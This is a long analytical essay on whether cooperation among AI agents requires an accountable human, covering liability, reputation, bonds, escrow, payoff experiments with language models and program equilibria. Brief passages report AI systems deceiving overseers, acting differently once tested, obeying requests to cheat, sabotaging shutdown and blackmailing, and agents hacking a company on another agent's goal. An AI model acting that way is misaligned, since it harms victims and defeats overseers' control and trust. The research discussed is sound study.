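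Another experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that participants were about as generous to people who had chosen to let a language model decide for them as to people whose decision had been given to the model at random.

### Principals with little to lose

The supplier with only 20,000 cannot pay what a court would order, which lawyers call a judgment-proof problem. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a supplier treats a loss of 100,000 as a loss of 20,000, because the victim bears the other 80,000. It therefore takes too little care and engages too readily in risky activities.

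AI agents could make the problem more common. Someone with few assets can run an agent cheaply, and the agent may be able to do far more damage than its owner could pay for. The householder in Arbel and colleagues' example could hardly compensate a defence contractor. A wealthy owner could also become judgment-proof by placing the agent in a company that owns almost nothing.

Liability insurance would help, but the parties that most need it have little reason to buy it. If the small supplier takes no care, full cover would cost it at least 2,000 a year, whereas going without costs it 2% × 20,000 = 400 on average. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, but this would work only if somebody could assess the agent before it does any harm. If the insurer can check whether a supplier tested its agent, it can charge about 500 to those that did and 2,000 to those that didn't, and the 1,500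 difference again makes care worthwhile. Otherwise everyone pays the same premium and moral hazard returns.

### What people ask their agents to do

A principal who expects to be held liable for harm still has to turn that expectation into better instructions. Experiments have found that delegation itself can change what people ask for, for better or worse.

Köbis and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them a cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a program report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number on the die, such as reporting a three as a three, and about half were honest when they chose example data to train the program. A third group only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, and about 15% of them chose full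 accuracy. The pattern was nearly the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate.

The 15% isn't perfectly comparable with the 95%, because anyone who set the dial even one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheater. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reports. Their explanation is that the dial let people profit from a lie without asking for one, which spared them the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest.

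Vague instructions may protect a principal in court as well. An owner who only turned a dial towards profit can say they never foresaw the lie, and California's law still allows arguments about foreseeability. If vague instructions do offer this protection, the prospect of liability could lead some principals to write vaguer instructions instead of more careful ones.

Other experiments found that delegation made people more cooperative. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) report that people facing a social dilemma involving self-driving cars cooperated more when they programmed the cars than when they drove themselves. They suggest that programming in advance makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines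 Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch explains that he had expected the opposite because earlier research on human intermediaries suggested that AI representatives might make people more selfish.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a game that resembles preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. When the fund reaches 120, a player who gave a fair share of 2 per round ends with 20, while one who gave nothing and let the others make up the difference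 ends with 40.

Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves. Thirteen of 15 did when each player picked one of five ready-made agents, and seven of eight did when players set up their own agents. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent commits its owner to a strategy, because the owner cannot give in to temptation or retaliate halfway through. With so few groups, however, the difference between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 could easily be due to chance. Payoffs also varied more among players who used agents.

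A larger follow-up shows a drawback of such commitments. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people in groups of four. Each player started with 40, and each group had to reach a target of 80 or face a 50% risk of losing everything. At these odds, players end up with 20 on average whether they all contribute nothing or all contribute a fair share of 20, so they have less reason to contribute than at a 90% risk.

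People who programmed an agent contributed something in more of the rounds than people who played for themselves. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 units, groups with agents also contributed more in total, averaging about 92 in the first game, more than they needed. But when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, and groups with agents did so significantly less often. People playing for themselves can adjust in the last rounds if the fund is short, whereas a program can make only the adjustments its owner thought of in advance, so a group with agents can miss the target even when the owners meant to cooperate.

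The two sets of findings probably differ partly because delegation removed different things. In the die-rolling task it removed the discomfort of lying, and nobody else's behaviour affected the payoff. In the group games it removed the temptation to change course, and players did better if the others also stuck to a cooperative plan. How explicit the instructions were may also matter, but it can't fully explain the difference, because even people who wrote exact rules for the die-rolling program were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves.

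In the die-rolling and group games, nobody fined a principal for what the agent had done to others, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about whether liability improves instructions. They count against the causal reading in one respect, because many people in the group games chose cooperative agents even though they faced no penalty for choosing selfish ones. But those people still stood to lose money if their group failed, so the games don't remove the human stake altogether.

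### Whether the agent does what the principal wants

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents, and compared how human participants and language models responded. Both almost always complied with requests for honest reports. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the models complied about 95% of the time in the die-rolling task and about 60% of the time in a second task, which involved under-reporting income subject to a tax for the Red Cross. The human participants complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money.

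This obedience is a reasonable argument for the claim that cooperation among AI systems requires an accountable human with something at stake. The agent is honest when an owner who fears a lawsuit asks it to be, so the owner's stake does affect its conduct. And if an owner with nothing to fear asks for fraud, there is no employee who might refuse. Honest dealing therefore depends more on the owner's incentives than it did when the agents were people.

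The argument is weaker if developers can make agents refuse to cheat. Köbis and colleagues added various warnings to requests to cheat. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on three of the four models, which still mostly complied. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. An owner who wants to cheat will not add that ban, so the company that supplies the agent would have to add one for each task, and would need its own reason to do so. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

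A well-meaning owner may also fail to get what they ask for. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI system to writing a contract, which can never cover every contingency, and they warn that even the developer cannot be sure what goal a trained system pursues. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated matters, and suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. If training can have such unexpected effects, a principal who spends 1,000 on improving an agent can't be certain of reducing the risk.

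Rauba and colleagues cite studies, mostly in simulated settings, in which language models hid information from their overseers or deceived them when their goals conflicted. An agent like that might do well in its owner's tests and behave differently afterwards, so testing would reduce the apparent risk more than the real one. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary commercial use.

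They propose giving agents better incentives, as an employer might. In their example, a mine owner cannot see whether a worker is digging hard. The gold is worth either 2,000 or 500, and hard work raises the chance of the better result from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the worker does not dig hard, and the owner's expected profit is 1,000. If the owner instead pays 100 for a good result and nothing for a bad one, the worker digs hard and the expected profit rises to about 1,433, without anyone watching the worker. The bonus works because the worker wants the money, but paying an AI agent's owner 100 would not change the agent's behavior unless the owner could pass the incentive on to it. Paying the agent would not change its behavior either, unless its own gains and losses affected its choices.

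## What an AI agent could itself stand to lose

An owner's loss affects an AI agent's conduct only through a series of steps, several of which can fail. It would be more direct to make the agent itself lose something when it cheats, such as its reputation, its money or its permission to operate. If this worked, it would count heavily against the causal reading of the necessity claim, which requires the party with something at stake to be human. For it to work, the agent must not be able to escape the loss easily, and the loss must change what the agent does. It is also often unclear whether the loss falls on the agent or on whoever paid for it.

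### A good name at a low price

Reputation is the easiest thing to take from a cheat, because customers can do it by going elsewhere. In the monthly timber trade, a supplier that cheats once gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If it values each round at 0.9 times the one before, those lost earnings are worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 at the time it cheats, far more than the 2 it gains by cheating.

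Now suppose that the supplier's agent can return in the next round under a new name, which customers trust as much as the old one, at a cost of *k*. By cheating, it gains 2 now. It pays *k* a round later and then carries on as before, so honesty pays only if δ*k* ≥ 2, or

*k* ≥ 2/δ

If an agent gives the next round 0.9 times the weight of this one, *k*, the cost of a new name, must be at least about 2.2 to deter cheating. If a new name costs only 1, the agent can escape a loss of 18 by paying 0.9 in present terms. Greater patience hardly lowers the threshold, because even an agent that cares about the next round as much as this one will cheat if *k* is below 2. A program may need only a new account to make a fresh start, whereas a human trader may have to move to another town.

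However, customers don't have to trust new names immediately. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers first accept poor treatment. In the timber trade, customers might refuse to deal with any newcomer for two rounds, which leaves it with 1 in each. A cheat that returns under a new name then loses 2 in each round. When it cheats, that future loss is worth 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable. One round would not be enough. But honest newcomers also lose 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 on entry, because customers cannot tell them from returning cheats.

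Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which raise *k* directly but keep out traders who expect to earn little, and free names that nobody can replace. For AI agents, irreplaceable names would probably have to be limited to one per person or company, since software that can copy itself could get around a limit of one per agent. Identification would then require a human, even if the agent was the one to lose its reputation.

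### When a good reputation makes cheating worthwhile

In the timber example, every order is the same size. A supplier with a better reputation would normally get larger orders, so it could steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds a model around this effect.

An agent's reputation in the model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. Its level, *F*, is the agent's average rating, and its maturity, *M*, measures how much recent evidence supports that rating. Together they determine demand, *v*, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, *v* = √(*F* × *M*), so an agent with a rating of 0.81 attracts demand of 0.9 if its record is fully mature, but only 0.09 if its maturity is 0.01.

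In each round the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee, *f*, on each unit of demand. The agent also chooses how good its work will be. Better work costs more now but improves later ratings, which move part of the way towards the latest feedback in each round. If the agent cheats, it takes a larger share, θ, of the demand once. It then pays a restart cost, *k*, and continues either under a new name, with low *F* and *M*, or under its old name with a damaged record. In the version with a new name, it compares

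- honesty: *fv* − cost of quality + δ × (value of its reputation next round)
- cheating: θ*v* − *k* + δ × (value of a newcomer's reputation)

A better reputation makes both honesty and cheating more valuable, so it may make the agent more or less honest. If ratings change slowly enough to treat as fixed, an honest agent earns *fv* in every round, worth *fv*/(1 − δ) in total. A better reputation then makes cheating relatively more attractive if θ is greater than *f*/(1 − δ), meaning a single theft takes more from each unit of demand than all future fees would earn on it.

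Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 0.06, a theft share of 0.7, a restart cost of 0.05 and a newcomer's demand of 0.01. With δ = 0.9, future fees are worth 0.6 per unit of demand, less than the 0.7 that the agent can steal. The table applies the simplified formula to these numbers. Its last two columns add a bond equal to 10% of demand, which the agent deposits in advance and forfeits if it cheats. Holding the bond costs the agent 3% of the bond's value each round, because it could have used the money elsewhere.

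| Demand | Honest, no bond | Cheating, no bond | Honest, with bond | Cheating, with bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.342 | 0.315 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a bond, the agent is honest while its business is small but cheats once demand exceeds about 0.45, even though in this simplified case it never rebuilds its reputation. With δ = 0.95 the result reverses, because future fees are then worth 1.2 per unit. In the model, the future counts for more when customers arrive more often, so a busy agent has a stronger reason to protect its reputation than one that gets an occasional large order.

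Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically for every combination of 300 ratings and 300 levels of maturity. The share of combinations in which cheating was profitable generally fell when the bond was larger or the agent gave more weight to the future. The simplified formula was almost exact when ratings and maturity moved 0.1% of the way towards new information each round, and less accurate with larger updates. These are shares of combinations, not of agents, so they don't predict how many agents would cheat in a real market.

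Cheating was also generally less attractive when the agent had to restart under a new name than when it kept the old one. In the timber example, the cheat wanted a new name because customers trusted it, but customers in this model don't trust new names. An agent that keeps its name, most of its rating and a long track record after cheating has lost little. A permanent name therefore deters misconduct only if the misconduct does lasting damage to the record attached to that name.

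It is less clear how long the damage should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a market should permanently blacklist an agent that broke one contract, perhaps by accident. Erasing old records might stop customers from crowding towards a few agents with long, favourable histories, and might make cooperation more robust. They also note that agents might be able to trade their records. A cheat could then buy a trusted name, and *k* would be the seller's price.

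### What bonds cost honest agents

In the table, a bond of 10% makes honesty the better choice at every level of demand. It also reduces the value of honest work by 5%, from 0.60 to 0.57 at full demand. A cheat forfeits the bond once, but an honest agent bears the cost of locking it up in every round. If that cost is *a* per unit, the total over the agent's life is *a*/(1 − δ), or 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 in this example.

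The total cost of locking up a bond can exceed the bond. With *a* = 0.075 and δ = 0.95, an honest agent pays 1.5 over time for each unit it locks up, while a cheat forfeits only 1. A larger bond can then make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. In the simplified case, a larger bond never turns an honest agent into a cheat, but that result depends on Gatta and colleagues' assumption that the cost of locking up the bond stays below the fee. They leave the effect of larger bonds to later work.

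Bonds may also lower the quality of honest work. A larger bond leaves the agent with less profit from each unit of demand, so it has less reason to spend money improving its ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore favour the smallest bond that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on the bond, or accepting assets with few other uses, which cost less to lock up. But an asset may have few other uses because nobody wants it, and losing it would then deter no one.

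The model is theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested it on data from markets where AI agents trade. Its "agent" is any party that weighs present gains against future ones, which could be an AI system or the person who controls one, so we can't use the model to determine which of them needs something at stake.

### Putting bonds into practice

*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes AgentBound Tokens, which would combine an agent's identity, record and bond. An agent would lock up its tokens to gain access to risky work. For example, a trading agent might lock up a token certifying that it follows market rules to receive live stock exchange data. If it manipulated the market, it would automatically forfeit some of its tokens, a penalty known as slashing, and repeated offences would lead to a temporary ban. Chaffer describes the proposal as purely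 theoretical.

Proposed standards for Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly), would supply some of what is needed to give an agent something to lose. Gatta and colleagues describe one of them, ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, as having three public registries. The first gives each agent an identifier and records the address that controls it, the second holds feedback from clients, and the third holds supporting evidence such as cryptographic proofs. The identifier is lasting, but it doesn't have to be linked to a known person, and the controller can cheaply create another.

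ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, covers escrow, in which a payment is held until the work is done. In the timber sale, the buyer's agent would deposit the price, the supplier's agent would submit evidence of delivery, and an evaluator would either release the money or refund it. A supplier that doesn't deliver isn't paid, and a buyer can't cancel the payment once the lorry has left. Escrow removes the gain from cheating instead of adding a loss, so it can support cooperation between agents that have nothing else at stake.

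Escrow relies heavily on the evaluator to know whether the timber arrived and was any good. Escrow also covers only the price. If a missing delivery idles a factory at a cost of 100,000, a refund will not make up for the loss, though a bond might.

### Who funds the bond, and who judges

Chaffer does not say where an agent gets its first tokens. If its owner buys them, a human bears the loss when the agent forfeits them. The owner has already paid, so nobody needs to trace them or collect the money, but they still have to respond to the loss by improving the agent.

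A large enough bond can be expensive. The timber supplier described earlier needed about 67,000 at stake before testing its agent was worthwhile, even if customers could always trace it. If the supplier could earn 5% on that money elsewhere, the bond would cost it 3,350 a year, while the testing it secured would have a net benefit of only 500. The supplier that owns only 20,000 could not fund the bond. It could pay a surety company to guarantee the amount, but the surety would then have its own money at stake and would want to know whether the agent was safe.

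The bond might instead come from money the agent has earned. If the owner can withdraw that money, the owner loses when the bond is forfeited. If nobody can, as with the ownerless trading system described earlier, the agent may be the only party that loses anything. This last arrangement would best test the causal reading.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) suggests that agents could use scores for past performance as collateral instead of money, and that a default would damage the score. Xu also argues that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way". If that is right, it isn't clear why damage to a score would matter more to the agent than a fine. Perhaps a low score would work by keeping the agent out of future work, whether or not the agent cares. But a score can't repay the victim, and a new agent has no score to offer. Agents in Xu's system also issue their own identities, so an agent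 with a ruined score could start again with a new identity.

Somebody also has to decide whether an agent has misbehaved. In Chaffer's proposal, panels of humans and high-scoring AI agents judge disputes, and members forfeit their own tokens if they are corrupt. As a partial check on the panels, human reviewers would examine contested penalties and could override automatic ones in rare cases. Humans therefore keep a role as judges, but this is not the role that the necessity claim describes, because a judge need not answer for the agent or lose anything when the agent cheats.

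### Assets that a court could seize

A court can take an agent's money only if the agent legally owns some. If AI agents became legal persons, an option Hadfield and Koh consider, the law would therefore have to let them hold assets in their own names and under their own control. A court or a digital equivalent would also need a way to seize those assets.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register of AI agents with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a legal object with defined attributes and offers legal protections to encourage people to register. Full registration requires an agreed way of settling disputes and a surety bond, posted through a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves money when set conditions are met). Werbach expects the information in the register to make an insurance market possible without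 a government mandate.

Limited liability, one of the incentives in Werbach's design, makes the loss fall on the agent's assets instead of the owner's. This gives the agent something to lose, but it also tempts owners to keep those assets small, which recreates the judgment-proof company. The surety bond helps with this problem at the top tier. As a last resort, Werbach would also keep veil-piercing, the power of courts to make a company's owners pay.

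Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI agents. Thin identification connects each act to a human principal, so the law can hold that person responsible. Thick identification picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals. Penalizing AI agents directly requires thick identification, because a penalty on one AI system doesn't deter another.

Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate that leads to the human owners, which provides thin identification. Thick identification is supposed to develop through incentives. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those running a corporation would share control only with systems that had the same goals. Corporations that chose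 badly would waste their resources and close. The survivors should act like single agents, and should avoid paying damages because that would leave less to spend on their goals.

The argument is plausible for systems with long-term goals that money can advance. It is weaker for an agent that somebody starts just to buy one load of timber, because the agent has no use for money afterwards. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train today's agents to pursue narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served. Even if algorithmic corporations dealt honestly with each other, that wouldn't refute the causal reading, because their human owners lose money when the corporations pay damages.

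### Copies, deletions and replacements

In Arbel and colleagues' story about the householder's network, an agent made seventeen copies of itself, so the eighteen programs might be one agent or eighteen. Suppose one of them approved the illegal connection and a court ordered its deletion. If the other seventeen pursue the same goal, deleting one copy would hardly set back that goal, so the threat would deter very little. Penalizing all eighteen would be more effective but would also punish copies that did nothing wrong. This may be less unfair than punishing a whole family for one member's crime, since identical copies in the same position would probably have behaved in much the same way. If the copies share a bank account, a court could fine the account without deciding how many agents there are.

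Some agents in the story had stopped running before anyone noticed the harm. An agent that gives no weight to anything after its task has a δ of 0, so no later loss can deter it. A bond is in place before the task begins, but forfeiting it after the agent has stopped running hurts only whoever supplied the money.

Replacement creates the opposite problem, because an agent's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. A developer can put a new model behind an agent that has years of good ratings, and customers then rely on a record that a different model earned. Companies also keep their names when their staff change, but they rarely replace everyone overnight. A register could require owners to report each change of model and lower the maturity of the agent's record after each one. This would inform customers more accurately, but it would also discourage owners from installing safer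 models.

### Whether a loss changes what the AI does

A loss can affect an AI agent's conduct in several ways. The agent may take into account a penalty described in its instructions. A developer may use losses in training, as in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to make choices with poor results less often. Or agents that lose too much may run out of money and disappear, as unsuccessful strategies do in the evolutionary models.

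Training clearly can work, since some pricing algorithms learned to collude through reinforcement learning. But forfeiting a bond does not by itself retrain a language model. Someone, often the owner or developer, has to feed the result back into its training, stored notes or next instructions, and needs a reason to do so. Removing agents that lose money also depends on the owners, because it achieves nothing if they replace those agents with copies of the same model.

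It is harder to say whether language models respond sensibly to penalties they read about. Hadfield and Koh cite one study that found them behaving much like textbook expected-utility maximisers, and another that disputes whether their preferences are stable. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question by changing the size of every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma without changing the incentives.

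In each game, two copies of the same model played suspects under interrogation. If both cooperated with each other, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The instructions in most languages told the models to minimise their total penalty over ten rounds. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. They also varied the language of the prompt and told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Five models played 10,000 games and made 200,000 decisions in total.

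The factor affected every model. Game theory predicts that it would not affect a player that cares only about its penalties, just as it should not matter whether a contract states all its prices in dollars or cents.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Change as the penalties grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Fell, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then levelled off |
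| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose sharply |

All five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, as long as no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. All five were also influenced more by their own previous move than by their partner's, which matters because retaliation deters only players that respond to it.

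Han and colleagues suggest several possible explanations. Numbers below 1 are less common in text and the models process them differently, which would fit the finding that the largest changes came at the low end. The story and the description of the player did not change with the penalties, so they may have had more influence when the penalties looked small. Differences in training could also contribute. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It is also limited because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but asked the models to maximise a reward, and because three of the five models are small, inexpensive versions whose results may not hold for the strongest systems.

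This experiment does not show whether a fine would deter these models, because the researchers scaled every payoff by the same factor, whereas a fine lowers only the payoff from cheating. But the results make the effect of a fine hard to predict. If a model changes its behaviour when 2 becomes 0.02 and 6 becomes 0.06, then how a contract expresses the fine may matter, as well as whether the fine exceeds the gain from cheating.

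Earlier work by the same group found similar inconsistencies in models that have since been replaced. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large tended to do the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

Their other experiment is closer to a test of deterrence, because it did change the incentives. Three copies of a model each chose whether to put 10 into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally. A contributor got back about 3.7 of its own 10 at the lowest multiplier and about 9.7 at the highest, so the gain from contributing nothing fell from 6.3 to 0.3. All three models tested generally contributed more as the multiplier rose. The smaller gain from cheating may explain this, but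 a higher multiplier also made each contribution more valuable to the other players, and Huynh and colleagues' results don't show which change mattered. Each result was also an average over only six to ten runs.

Threatening to switch a model off can also affect its behaviour, though not always as intended. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. A threat of deletion will not make an agent a more honest supplier if it leads the agent to fight the person making the threat.

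### Responding to a penalty and suffering one

The models in these experiments responded to penalties that were only numbers in a prompt, and nobody took anything from them when a game ended. Conversely, a market could take the whole bond of an agent that never checks its balance, and the agent would behave exactly as before. An agent that uses its money to pursue a goal and changes its conduct to avoid losing that money has something at stake in a practical sense, whether or not it feels anything.

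Deterrence depends only on how an agent responds to the prospect of a loss. A chess program protects its queen because losing the queen makes a win less likely, whether or not the program minds the loss. Likewise, an AI agent that reliably avoided forfeiting its bond would give other agents a reason to deal with it, even if no human shared the loss. The language-model experiments do not yet show such reliability.

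Suffering may matter more to someone who thinks a wrongdoer deserves to be worse off, since no loss of money would satisfy that demand if the AI system has no experiences. A bond can still compensate the furniture maker, whether or not the agent responds to losing it, as long as somebody put enough money in.

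## Cooperation that rests on commitment or shared aims

Fines, lost business and forfeited bonds deter cheating by leaving the cheater worse off. Agents that want the same thing don't need these penalties, and agents that can bind themselves before either acts may not. If such agents can cooperate when nobody could penalize them or their owners, the causal reading of the necessity claim is wrong.

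### Wanting the same thing

Animals often help their relatives even when this leaves them with fewer offspring of their own. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained this by counting copies of genes. Helping a relative can still spread the animal's genes if the relative gains enough and the two are closely enough related. Relatives whose interests overlap only partly sometimes also police each other. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid.

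In the timber game, an agent has no reason to cheat, whatever its partner does, if it values its partner's payoff at least two-thirds as much as its own. Suppose each agent adds its partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and cheating is worth 5, so the agent cooperates when *w* is at least 2/3. If the partner cheats, cooperating is worth 5*w* and cheating is worth 1 + *w*, so the agent cooperates when *w* is at least 1/4. At a weight of 1/2, which is how closely full siblings are related, the agent would cooperate if its partner cheated but cheat if its partner cooperated.

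Developers could in principle build agents like this. Hadfield and Koh observe that a firm's AI agents might have reward functions that leave them no reason to shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary.

Agents with a weight of 0.7 are a fairer test of the causal reading than agents with exactly the same goal, which are too easy a case. Each agent still cares more about its own side, which would make 2 more by cheating, but it delivers in every round, even if no human would lose anything when it cheated. This refutes the causal reading as a claim about all AI agents. Somebody has to give the agents that weight, but a developer with nothing at stake could do it.

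Something similar may have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that reports describe agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human. OpenAI was identifiable and had a lot to lose, but its stake was a reason to stop this cooperation, so that stake can't explain why the agents cooperated. The agents may have sacrificed less than it seems, because it isn't clear that an agent loses anything when its run ends.

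Shared aims are little help to the furniture maker, whose agent can't tell what an unfamiliar supplier's agent cares about. Suppose only the supplier can cheat, and the furniture maker gets 1 if it doesn't order, 3 if it orders and the timber arrives, and 0 if it orders and the timber doesn't arrive. Ordering is worthwhile if at least a third of suppliers have agents that care enough to deliver. The furniture maker would need to know that proportion, and asking the agents won't reveal it, because a cheat loses nothing by claiming to care.

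### Programs that read each other

Selfish agents can cooperate too, if they can check each other's programs instead of each other's aims. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program to move on its behalf, and each program receives the other program's text before moving. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

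Suppose the furniture maker and the supplier both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each side earns 3. The table shows what happens if only the supplier submits something else.

| The supplier's program | The buyer's program | The supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the buyer's | Pays | 3 |
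| Different, and sends nothing | Cancels | 1 |
| Different, and delivers | Cancels | 0 |

The supplier can't get 5, because the buyer's program pays only if the supplier's program is identical to it, and an identical program delivers. Either side earns at most 1 by deviating. This works in a single round between strangers, with no court and no record of past conduct.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes program equilibrium as a game between the people who design the agents. These designers have to prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, or they would have no reason to submit the cooperative program. Nobody needs to know who they are, ask them for an explanation or fine them, so they don't need to be accountable. The designer could also be another AI system that chooses programs by their payoffs.

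Tennenholtz's result doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two programs that always cheat are still in equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing only its own program. Unfair bargains can also be stable. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that Tennenholtz showed programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. In the timber game that minimum is 1. So the buyer's program could always pay while the supplier's delivered only half the time, giving the buyer 1.5 and the supplier 4. A buyer that refused this bargain would get 1.

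The exact match is also very fragile. Two such programs will defect if one has an added comment, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++ (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). Each program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belonged on it.

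### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a proof about behaviour. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. If the rules of proof never yield a false statement, FairBot can't pay a supplier that sends nothing.

It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both succeed. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument has three steps:

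1. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. This follows from the text of the two programs, so it can itself be proved.
2. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
3. A proof of S therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Critch reports that he put this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

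FairBot as described can search forever, which no real program can do. Critch showed that the result still holds if the programs examine only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is large enough. Levine lists how large it must be as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have translated much of this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but some of their theorems still depend on unanswered questions about proof length.

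The limit on proof length can change the outcome. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If it examines only proofs of up to 10 characters, it will pay even a supplier whose whole program is "send nothing", because the proof that this supplier cheats is longer than that. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to find that proof. But if two of these programs meet and the limit is high enough, both defect, even though each cooperates by default. The reason is the argument above with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

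Proofs are poorly suited to today's AI agents in any case. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Even ordinary programs are hard to analyse when their authors don't want to be understood. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

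### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a program that has a small probability, such as 10%, of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move.

When two of these programs meet, one of the simulations eventually cooperates without running another. The program that ran that simulation copies its choice, and each earlier program does the same, so both original programs cooperate. If the chance of cooperating without running another simulation is 10%, this takes nine simulations on average. A supplier that always cheats is still paid 10% of the time, so it gets an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than the 3 it could have got by delivering.

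The method requires only running the other program, not understanding it. But the furniture maker would need a working copy of the supplier's agent, which the supplier may not want to hand over. The method also fails if the agent can tell a simulation from a real sale, since it could then deliver in the simulation and cheat in the sale.

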